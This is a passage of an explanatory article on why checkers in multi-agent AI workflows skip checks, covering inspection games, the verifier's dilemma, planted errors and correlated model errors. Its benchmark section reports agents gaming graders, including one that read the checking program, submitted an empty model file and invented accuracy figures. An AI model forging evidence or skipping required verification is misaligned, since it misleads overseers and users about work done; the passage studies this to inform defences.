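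Zhang and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, adding a reward from a separate model that scored each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. When the final grader is a program that tests specific facts, *VICT* (2026) traces each test back to the actions behind it and assigns credit to those actions. These tests may be harder to exploit than a model's scores, but *VICT* can credit a check only if it bears on something the grader tests.

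The experiments show that training on a shared outcome can lead a second agent to pass along the first agent's answer, at least for small models solving mathematics problems. However, neither accuracy nor influence directly measures whether an agent checked earlier work.

### Skipped steps and forged files

If a workflow requires evidence that a step took place, an agent can also fake that evidence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did this. Each model worked alone in a sandbox with a command line, Python and file access.

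The main tasks came in four families of six steps. In one family, the agent found an anomalous period in a service log, extracted the identifiers of the affected requests, joined them to other records, worked out the cause, and wrote and tested a fix. Agents were given the steps either separately or in chains of up to seven, where each step needed files from earlier ones. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the answers. A separate program searched the record of commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

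The most common type of exploit, at 31%, was what Thaman calls sequence manipulation, which includes skipping required verification steps and forging intermediate files. The results do not give separate figures for the two. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that it never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed the automated checks, and only the hidden recomputation exposed it. In its reasoning, the agent described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure.

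The table gives exploit rates for seven of the models. The harder versions have more data, tighter limits and more misleading files, but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
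| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The main evidence about training comes from the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly to imitate examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals for their standard cheating rates do not overlap: 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero also completed more tasks (81.2% versus 77.8%), so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would have chosen the model that cheated more.

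This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two models differ in all of their later training, as Thaman acknowledges. Among the other companies' models, exploit rates were also higher in those where reinforcement learning on reasoning played a larger part. But strong performance evidently does not require cheating, since Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest completion rate, 88.5%, and no detected exploits on standard tasks.

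Every model had a higher exploit rate on the harder tasks. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run also rose from 12 to 23. This fits the break-even rule, since honest work took more effort while the shortcuts still took little.

Exploits also became more common in longer chains. Rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman explains the jump by the tasks' design. In the first four steps, an agent can test its own output, for instance by counting records. The fifth step is the first one the grader tests on data the agent cannot see. On this account, agents cheat more when they can no longer confirm that honest work will pass, and the chain's length itself matters less.

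That explanation is plausible, but it rests on few runs. Each model ran five chains of each length. Across all models, that makes 65 five-step chains, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at that length represents about five chains. The breakdown by task family is also doubtful. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in individual families, but the described design provides only roughly 60 separately scored steps for each family, so those rates amount to less than one exploit.

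Thaman then changed the environment in four ways, first one at a time and then together:

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random variation in file names or embedded codes | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Stricter grading, with the grader's files protected | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together the changes removed 87.7% of exploits, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Verifying each step removed only about a third when used alone, because an agent could still copy answers from stray files or exploit a flawed grader. If each change had removed its share independently, 1.3% would have remained, so the combination did slightly better. The changes made cheating harder, which lowered what an agent could gain by skipping a step, without retraining the models or rewarding them for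 honest work.

The benchmark tested single agents, so it measures whether an agent fakes its own steps, but not whether it checks another agent's. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, but agent tasks can still have shortcuts. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three newer models that were told to look for shortcuts found ways to pass 22% of 1,860 agent tasks without solving them.

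### What orchestrators learn to count as finished

Training an orchestrator adds another problem, because the orchestrator sees only what its workers report. Zhang calls Moonshot's system the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how these products run agents in parallel, but not whether the companies train models to coordinate those agents.

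Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and kept the workers fixed. They give the reason in terms of credit assignment: a correct final answer does not mean that every worker did its job, and a wrong one does not mean that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward was

λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the final result

The first term rewards starting several workers, because orchestrators otherwise tended to do everything in sequence. This allowed reward hacking, in which an orchestrator starts many workers on meaningless subtasks, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

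It is unclear what counts as finishing a subtask. Kimi Team refer to "successful completion", but the main text of their report gives no test for success. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for a later version, calls the reward term "sub-task completion rate". If a subtask is finished once a worker returns something, a worker that reports a monthly rent as a yearly one has finished its subtask. All five steps of the warehouse job would then count as finished in every report, including the 22.6% that contain an error. If success instead required a correct result, the term would reward an orchestrator for catching and repairing mistakes.

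Once the two extra reward terms have disappeared, the incentive to check depends on how strict the final grading is. Keeping the workers fixed may help, since an orchestrator can learn how often particular workers are wrong and whether comparing their reports raises its reward. But Kimi Team began with small workers and later switched to larger ones. If the larger ones made fewer errors, checks that raised the reward early in training would have raised it less by the end.

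The training also limited the number of critical steps, which approximate the time a job takes. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own step plus the slowest worker's steps. Suppose building the cost table takes ten steps and checking the rents takes six. If the orchestrator starts both at once, the stage takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, and the check adds none. If it waits for the check before starting the table, the two stages take 7 + 11 = 18. The limit therefore favours checks that run alongside the work over checks that hold it up. A parallel check can still find the wrong rent, but the table may already contain it.

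The trained system of an orchestrator and its workers reached 78.4% accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. Kimi Team suggest that parallel work is especially useful for tasks such as verifying information across several sources, but they did not measure how often the orchestrator checked its workers' reports.

*Uno-Orchestra* ties savings to success more explicitly. An accepted run scores 1 minus a fraction of its cost, while a rejected run scores at most 0.10, however low its cost. An orchestrator therefore gains little from saving on a run that the verifier rejects. It still gains from skipping a check when the verifier misses the error or, far more often, when there was no error to find.

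An orchestrator also has to decide when the results are good enough to deliver. Stopping early saves the work of another check. Cemri and colleagues list ending the job too soon as a failure mode. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains this decision.

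## Why checkers stop checking when errors are rare

The calculations so far treat the chance of an error as fixed. When that chance depends on how often workers expect to be checked, economists model the situation as an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on how often the other side does its job.

### A worker that can cut corners

Suppose the worker that collects the rents can save $0.40 (*e*) by copying figures from search results instead of opening the listings. For simplicity, assume copied figures are always wrong and figures from the listings are always right. If a check catches a copied figure, the worker loses $1 (*F*). A check still costs the checker $0.20 (*c*) and catches 80% of errors (*d*), but the checker now earns a bounty of $5 for each error it finds (*B*).

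No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the checker always checks, the worker does best to open the listings. The checker then finds nothing and does best to stop, so the worker goes back to copying, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random, using probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

For the worker, the expected penalty must equal the saving. If *q* is the share of outputs that the checker checks, then

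*q* × *d* × *F* = *e*, so *q* = *e* / (*dF*) = 0.40 / (0.8 × 1) = 50%

For the checker, the expected bounty must equal the price of the check. If *p* is the share of outputs on which the worker cuts corners, then

*p* × *d* × *B* = *c*, so *p* = *c* / (*dB*) = 0.20 / (0.8 × 5) = 5%

This holds only if the penalty and the bounty are large enough. With a penalty below $0.50, the worker would always cut corners, and with a bounty below $0.25, the checker would never check.

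### Why harsher penalties reduce checking

The worker's penalty appears only in the formula for checking, and the checker's bounty appears only in the formula for corner-cutting. The table shows the consequences, assuming someone repairs every error the checker finds.

| Change | Corners cut | Outputs checked | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| Penalty doubled to $2 | 5% | 25% | 4% |
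| Bounty doubled to $10 | 2.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Price of a check halved to $0.10 | 2.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 4% | 40% | 2.4% |

Doubling the penalty makes the worker more careful at first. The checker then finds fewer errors and checks less, until cutting corners is as attractive as before. The worker ends up cutting corners just as often, and more errors get through because there are fewer checks.

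Tsebelis (1990) found that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium between criminals and the police. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the general pattern that when both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

A larger bounty reduces corner-cutting without raising the operator's average cost. In this example, the checker at equilibrium finds half as many errors with a $10 bounty as with a $5 one, so the operator pays an average of $0.10 per output in bounties either way, which just covers the price of the checks.

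Both results depend on how freely the checker can choose its checking rate. If the operator fixes the rate at 50%, any penalty above $1 makes careful work the better choice for the worker. A checker paid in bounties loses income when errors disappear. If it could commit to checking 49% of outputs, the worker would always work carelessly, and the checker would make about $1.86 per output instead of breaking even. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, also argues that bounties can backfire.

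Evidence from people is mixed. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) points out that many field studies have failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime, and the inspection game offers an explanation. But punishment did deter people in the laboratory, which *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes to the limits of human strategic thinking. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that the paradox can also disappear when players' strategies evolve in a population instead of being calculated.

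### The verifier's dilemma

Corner-cutting never falls to zero in this game, because a checker with nothing to find would stop checking. Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. On the Ethereum blockchain, computers called miners used to compete for a reward by adding the next block of transactions. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains that the rules also required every miner to check everyone else's transactions but paid nothing for this. Some transactions took a long time to check, and a miner that skipped them got a head start on the next block. The worker that builds the warehouse cost table has much the same incentive to skip checks.

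Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem with three assumptions:

- A checker reports only "success" or "fail".
- Honest work always passes an honest check.
- An honest check costs something.

Under these assumptions, no system of payments can have an equilibrium in which workers are always honest and checkers always check. If workers were always honest, every honest check would return "success", so a checker could report "success" without checking and collect the same payment for less work. The checker would therefore have a reason to stop checking, so the arrangement would not be an equilibrium. This result does not rule out a mixed equilibrium, in which some cheating continues.

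Paying checkers extra for catching cheats does not solve the problem. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a system that checks the training of machine-learning models. The checker earns the most by approving everything without checking when the rate of cheating is below the cost of a check divided by the extra pay for finding a cheat. This ratio is the threshold *c*/(*dB*) with perfect detection.

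Language models often violate the second assumption, because a careful worker can still make mistakes. If the rate of these mistakes alone exceeds *c*/(*dB*), the checker always has a reason to check. With a $5 bounty, that rate must be above 5%. The dilemma therefore becomes more serious as workers become more reliable.

### What skipping was worth on Ethereum

How much a miner could gain by skipping checks depended mainly on how long the checks took. In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) measured the computing time of about 324,000 transactions and used the results to simulate the network. Ethereum limits the computation in each block, so they tried several limits, from the 8 million units then in force up to 128 million. New blocks arrived about every 12 seconds.

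The table gives results for a miner that has 10% of the network's computing power and skips its checks while the other miners do theirs. Gains and losses are relative to the share of rewards that its computing power would normally earn.

| | Limit of 8 million | Limit of 128 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to check a block | 0.23 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Effect of skipping if every block is valid | gain of under 2% | gain of about 22% |
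| Effect if 4% of blocks are deliberately invalid | loss of about 5% | gain of 13.6% |

In the last row, a special node keeps producing invalid blocks. A miner that skips its checks may build on one of them, and the miners that do check then reject its new block, so it loses the reward. This made checking the better choice at the lower limit but not at the higher one, because checks there took 14 times as long. Faster checks also helped. In a similar calculation for the higher limit, spreading the work over four processors cut a non-checking miner's gain from about 22% to 12%.

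Alharby and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis because they assumed full blocks and left out simple payments, which are quick to check. They also did not observe whether real miners skipped checks, and Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022. In AI workflows too, checkers gain more by skipping checks when checking takes more effort and errors are rarer, so adding errors on purpose can make checking worthwhile.

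### Planting errors

Planting errors keeps a checker checking if planted and real errors together make up at least *c*/(*dB*) of the outputs. With a $5 bounty, this threshold is 5%. If real errors occur in 1% of outputs, the operator has to plant errors in about another 4%. A $40 bounty, equal to the user's loss, would lower the threshold to 0.625%.

Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner had earlier proposed this idea for TrueBit, a system for outsourced computation, in which someone pays strangers' computers to do a calculation. TrueBit would deliberately force errors so that checkers always had something to find. Alharby and colleagues took the idea for their invalid blocks from this proposal.

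Planting errors has drawbacks. In the warehouse job, a checker with an 80% detection rate misses a fifth of them, so the operator must keep a list and remove any that remain before the report reaches the user. If the operator plants errors in 5% of the outputs at all five steps, 22.6% of reports will contain at least one planted error. Planting the errors in copies that never go to a user is safer, but the operator then pays to check material that nobody needs. On Ethereum, honest miners would have had to spend time checking and rejecting the invalid blocks, and Alharby and colleagues expected the network to be very hesitant to accept this.

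Planting errors also fails if checkers can recognise them, because they can then collect the bounties for the planted errors and ignore everything else. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language-model computations spread over many machines, addresses this by sending test and real requests through the same interface in the same format. It also requires checkers to commit to their results before they learn which parts they will have to show, so they cannot do only the work that someone will inspect.

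A planted error can also be too easy to find. If the operator plants a fake rent table in which every figure is wrong, the checker can expose it by opening a single listing. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* objects to inserting entirely fake work because it rewards checkers for doing only a fraction of their job. The paper instead proposes a "capture-the-flag" method, in which the worker trains a model in stages, using a prescribed sequence of random numbers for each. In some stages, the worker secretly uses one of two alternative sequences, called flags. The training is valid with any of these sequences, so a missed flag does no harm, but the checker has to repeat the stage to find out which sequence the worker used.

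The second type of flag matters because, with only one type, a checker could try just the normal sequence, find a mismatch, and report "flag" without ruling out cheating. With two types, it would have to guess between them, and a wrong guess loses twice what a correct one earns. In a warehouse version, the worker might take certain rents from the second suitable listing instead of the first. Both rents would be acceptable, but only a checker that opened the listings could tell which one the worker had used.

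The reward for finding a flag must be more than 2/*η* + 1 times the cost of repeating one stage, where *η* is the share of stages with a flag. If 20% of stages have flags and repeating a stage costs $0.20, the reward must exceed 11 times that cost, or $2.20. More flags give the checker a stronger incentive, but they also add work, because the checker often has to repeat a flagged stage twice.

### Bounties and false alarms

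A bounty encourages a checker to report errors, including ones that are not there. Suppose 5% of outputs contain errors, and the operator investigates every report and pays $5 for each real error. A checker that flags every output without looking earns 0.05 × $5 = $0.25 per output on average, while one that checks only breaks even after the cost of checking. The operator has to pay to investigate every flagged output.

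A penalty for false alarms prevents checkers from profiting by flagging everything. At a 5% error rate, flagging everything produces 19 false alarms for each real error, so a penalty of about $0.26 per false alarm cancels the $5 bounty. Honest checkers also pay the penalty when they flag correct work by mistake. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs loses about $0.025 per check, and the bounty must rise to about $5.63 to make up for this.

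In the system that Jain and colleagues designed, anyone who challenges a result must first put down a deposit, which they lose if the result was right. The challenger must also identify the error precisely, so that settling the dispute takes little computation. For a multiplication of two large tables of numbers, the challenger names one wrong cell and lists the running totals that lead to the correct value. The other side must then point to a faulty step in that list, and the network checks only that step instead of repeating the whole multiplication. Similarly, a checker of warehouse rents could name the city and quote the listing, so that the orchestrator would need to open only one page.

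Deposits do not guarantee that anyone checks. The design assumes that either at least one participant is able and willing to check each result in full, or enough participants each check part of it.

### Paying checkers by comparing their reports

All these payments require someone to establish eventually whether a checker was right. Peer prediction avoids this by having several checkers examine the same output separately and paying each according to how its report compares with the others'. Paying for agreement alone would not work when errors are rare, because checkers could agree almost every time by always approving.

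*It Takes Two* combines peer prediction with flags. In its worked example, half of the stages in a training job carry one of two flags, and each checker examines half of the stages, chosen at random. If no one cheats, a checker sees nothing unusual in 75% of stages. When one checker sees nothing in a stage, that stage is less likely to have a flag, so the chance that the other checker also saw nothing rises to 83%. The scoring table uses this difference. Each checker earns 2.10 times the cost of a check if both report "normal", but a checker who reports "normal" when the other reports a flag loses 7.16 times that cost.

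The resulting average gains, after subtracting the cost of checking, are as follows, where the other checker is honest and a check costs 1:

| What the checker does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Checks honestly and finds nothing | +0.22 |
| Checks honestly and finds a flag | +0.47 |
| Checks honestly and finds cheating | +0.20 |
| Reports "normal" without checking | −0.22 |
| Reports a flag without checking | −0.90 |
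| Reports cheating without checking | −0.20 |

Honest work is therefore the only strategy that pays, even when nobody cheats. The theorem doesn't apply here because checkers report more than "success" or "fail", and because honest work no longer always looks the same. The incentives hold as long as less than 4.5% of the work is dishonest.

However, the mechanism depends heavily on the other checkers' honesty. If both checkers always report "normal" without looking, each earns 2.10 per stage, compared with an average of 0.28 for honest checking, and neither can gain by starting to check. By the paper's formula, this table guarantees the right incentives only if at most about 1.4% of a checker's peers misbehave, although larger payments can raise that limit. Sharing findings also weakens the mechanism, because one checker can do the work while the others copy its report.

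Peer prediction also assumes that only the truth makes two checkers see the same thing. But two copies of one language model may well miss the same error and earn a reward for agreeing.

Blockchains need such schemes because they have no central authority that everyone trusts. A company running its own agents usually knows where it planted errors, so it can score each checker on whether it finds them. This is simpler and removes the incentive for checkers to coordinate on approving everything.

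### Whether language models play this way

The theory assumes that players respond to incentives and can act unpredictably. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested both assumptions on six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models played a game in which two players each pick one of two options. One player wants the choices to match, and the other wants them to differ. As in the inspection game, a player's equilibrium behaviour depends on the other player's payoffs. If the prize for matching on one option rises, the player who wants to match should therefore still choose that option half the time.

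The models did not behave this way. When the prize was highest and the models reasoned step by step, each of the six chose that option in at least 95% of replies, close to the 96% that an earlier experiment found for people. In all 48 replies that Foster sampled from three of the models, the model worked out the correct mixture and then justified a single choice, so lack of knowledge does not always explain the behavior.

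If models respond to their own payoffs in the same way in an inspection game, a harsher penalty would make workers more careful, as it did with people in the laboratory, and a larger bounty would make checkers check more. The paradox about penalties may therefore poorly predict how a language model responds to payoffs described in a prompt.

The models were also bad at acting randomly on request. When Foster told them to pick one option with a given probability, such as 25%, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier option. An agent told to check a random quarter of its inputs might therefore check none. When the models could see their earlier choices and had to pick each option half the time, five of the six switched options in 80–99% of consecutive decisions, a pattern that a worker could easily predict. Access to a random-number tool cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points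 to 1–3. In the game, though, several models often didn't use the tool, and an opponent could still exploit four of the six. It is safer for the operator's software to choose which outputs an agent checks.

Only one of these experiments used an inspection game. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who could work or shirk over 150 rounds, against an algorithm that played the employer and adapted to their choices. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, and 27.8 when the prompt made it predict the employer's move first. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with that prompt, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Higher earnings therefore do not necessarily mean a model understood its opponent.

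The experiment is weak evidence about checkers, because the models never played the inspector and it did not test how a larger penalty or bounty would change their behaviour. It does suggest that some models can adapt to an inspector when they play the worker.

The dilemma can arise even if models don't calculate whether checking is worthwhile, because operators do. A deployed model with fixed weights does not check less after a hundred clean outputs unless it can see that record. The operator sees both the record and the cost of the checks, so removing the check looks sensible once the error rate falls below the user's break-even point of 0.625% of outputs. But if errors were rare only because workers had been trained or selected under that check, the errors may return once it is gone.

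### The same problem in training

Training can produce a lazy checker without any bounty or opponent. Suppose a developer trains a checker on warehouse outputs, 95% of which are right, and scores it by the share of its verdicts that are correct. A checker that approves everything scores 95%. One that does its job, catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 10% of right outputs, scores

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 89.5%

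Training would favour a checker that approves every output without checking it. At this detection rate, careful checking scores higher only if it wrongly flags fewer than 4.2% of correct outputs. Even with no false alarms, it raises the score only from 95% to 99%. If the reward also subtracts token costs, a $0.20 check is justified only if each correct verdict is worth more than $5. This is the same as the bounty threshold, since both depend on *p* × *d*.

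One remedy is to score right and wrong outputs separately and average the two results. A checker that approves everything then scores 50%, while the careful checker scores 85%. Another is to train on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which amounts to planting errors at a very high rate. Developers can also reward a checker for the specific faults it reports instead of for its overall verdict.

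A checker trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs may learn to expect errors in half of what it sees, and so flag too much in real use, where errors are rare. If training raised the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags from 10% to 20%, fewer than one in five of its flags would be right, and the workers or the orchestrator would have good reason to ignore them.

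## What a second or third checker adds

An operator who doubts one checker can add more. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. This ideal case also assumes that each checker works as hard as it would alone.

Even in the ideal case, each added check saves much less than the one before. If the other steps in the warehouse report are right, an unchecked rent figure costs the user an average of $2.00. The first check saves $1.60 of that, the second saves $0.32, and the third saves $0.06, which is less than the $0.20 it costs.

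### Combining several verdicts

More checkers also raise more false alarms, so the operator needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. The table assumes three independent checkers, each of which catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. As before, 5% of outputs are wrong.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
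| One checker | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Three, any flag counts | 99.2% | 27.1% | 16% |
| Three, majority decides | 89.6% | 2.8% | 63% |
| Three, all must flag | 51.2% | 0.1% | 96% |

The 0.8% miss rate therefore applies only if the workflow acts on every flag, in which case five out of six flags are false. A majority vote misses 10.4% of errors but raises far fewer false alarms than a single checker.

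The best rule depends on the mistakes the checkers tend to make. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of hardware designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. With reviewers like these, a second checker is more useful for checking whether flagged errors are real than for looking for more errors.

### When checkers miss the same errors

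Suppose that 30% of each checker's misses are errors that every checker misses, perhaps because the listing words the rent ambiguously. These make up 6% of all errors, and no number of similar checkers will find them. If the remaining misses are independent, *n* checkers together miss

0.06 + 0.94 × (0.14 / 0.94)ⁿ

| Checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with shared misses |
|---|---|---|
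| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | almost none | 6.0% |

Approval is also less reassuring when checkers tend to miss the same errors. If three independent checkers all approve a rent figure, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.04%. With shared misses, it falls only to 0.33%, so anyone who assumes independence underestimates the risk about eightfold.

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Each model was wrong on 28–36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51.

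Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. Kohli's figure for the human annotators was 5.79.

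The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. If two warehouse checkers each missed 20% of errors and their misses were this strongly correlated, about 10% of errors would get past both, instead of the 4% expected if they missed errors independently.

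The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the sentences are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them. Mathematics has clearer answers, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found shared failures there too. Chen gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

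Chen proves that comparing models in pairs cannot establish how often they all fail. In the warehouse example with shared misses, any two of the three checkers both miss 8.1% of errors. From that figure alone, the share of errors that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 8.1%, so an operator has to test the whole group on the same planted errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On one set of benchmarks, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they did so 87% of the time. In that study, a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

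A second or third checker probably adds the least when all the checkers are copies of a single model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of a coding project.

### When each checker leaves the work to another

Each of several checkers may also work less hard than a lone checker would. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a job, but whoever does it ends up worse off than the rest, so each member would prefer somebody else to do it.

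Suppose that one check is enough to find an error, and that each checker loses $1 on average if nobody opens the listings. Opening them costs $0.20. A lone checker would always do it. If there are several and none knows what the others will do, the equilibrium in which they all behave alike is for each to check at random. The cost of checking must then equal the loss a checker risks by leaving the job to the rest:

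*c* = *a* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹

where *c* is the cost of the check, *a* is each checker's loss if nobody checks, *n* is the number of checkers and *q* is the chance that a given checker does not check. The chance that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ, or

(*c* / *a*)^(*n* / (*n* − 1))

| Checkers | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
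| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |

Going from two checkers to ten hardly changes the average number of checks, but it makes having no checks four times as likely. With several checkers, a checker stops checking because someone else might find the errors, rather than because errors are rare, as in the inspection game.

People who guard dangerous sites face a similar problem. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States hurried to deploy more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. A new guard might help the attackers, which would be a common mode error, where a single fault defeats several safeguards. Guards might rely on each other to stay alert, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers might take more risks because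 they felt better protected, which he calls overcompensation.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation from Sagan's three hypotheses, and the results supported two of them, including common mode error. Bunn (2004), replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's performance. He adds that the same issue arises whenever someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

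All three problems could arise in the warehouse workflow. The checkers may share a blind spot, each may leave the listings for another to check, and the worker may copy figures from search results because it expects three checks. It is less certain whether language models reduce their effort in this way. The experiments on mixed strategies found that models given a choice in a prompt often do not follow equilibrium predictions.

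### Deference and reduced effort

A later checker can also do the work properly and then abandon its own conclusion because others have reached a different one. This deference requires a different remedy from reduced effort. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) set out to measure how other agents affect effort, but their results are mostly about deference.

Shehata and Li ran 22,500 trials with three models. In each trial, the model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a set of log entries. Every prompt also offered a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. Most prompts added that one to five fictitious AI auditors, listed by name, would evaluate the answer. A single auditor expressed no opinion, but groups of two or more had supposedly agreed on the wrong identifier.

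The table shows how often each model was right when the surrounding text came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The models did not attempt GAIA's own tasks.

| Model | No auditors | One, no opinion | Two, endorsing the wrong answer | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |

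Shehata and Li call the decline "cognitive loafing", but they did not measure effort directly. Their "loafing rate" is how often a model adopts the wrong answer. One auditor without an opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy usually fell furthest with two auditors and then partly recovered. If the presence of others reduced effort, a single auditor should have lowered accuracy, and five should have lowered it more than two.

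GPT-5.4's reasoning also suggests that it deferred to the auditors. On text from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, its reasoning with two auditors scored an average of 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts, but only 23% of its answers were right. In many runs, it apparently found the evidence and still reported the auditors' answer. The score was 4.9 without auditors, so GPT-5.4 may also have done somewhat less work when there were two.

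The ninth combination is the clearest sign of something other than deference. It paired GPT-5.4 with text from Multi-Challenge, a benchmark of long conversations, and one auditor without an opinion cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those runs, so in most of the others it failed to give the right one.

The model in these trials was doing a task that others would review, rather than acting as a second checker. But a checker that reads "two earlier checkers approved this table" receives a similar kind of statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never yielded to the auditors, so models do not always defer.

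### How groups treat a lone objection

Real exchanges between agents can have the same result. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) cites Estornell and Liu's finding that agents in a minority tend to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it is right.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups had trouble sharing and weighing the evidence. Similarly, if only one checker knows that the warehouse rent is monthly, it might not mention this or might fail to persuade the others.

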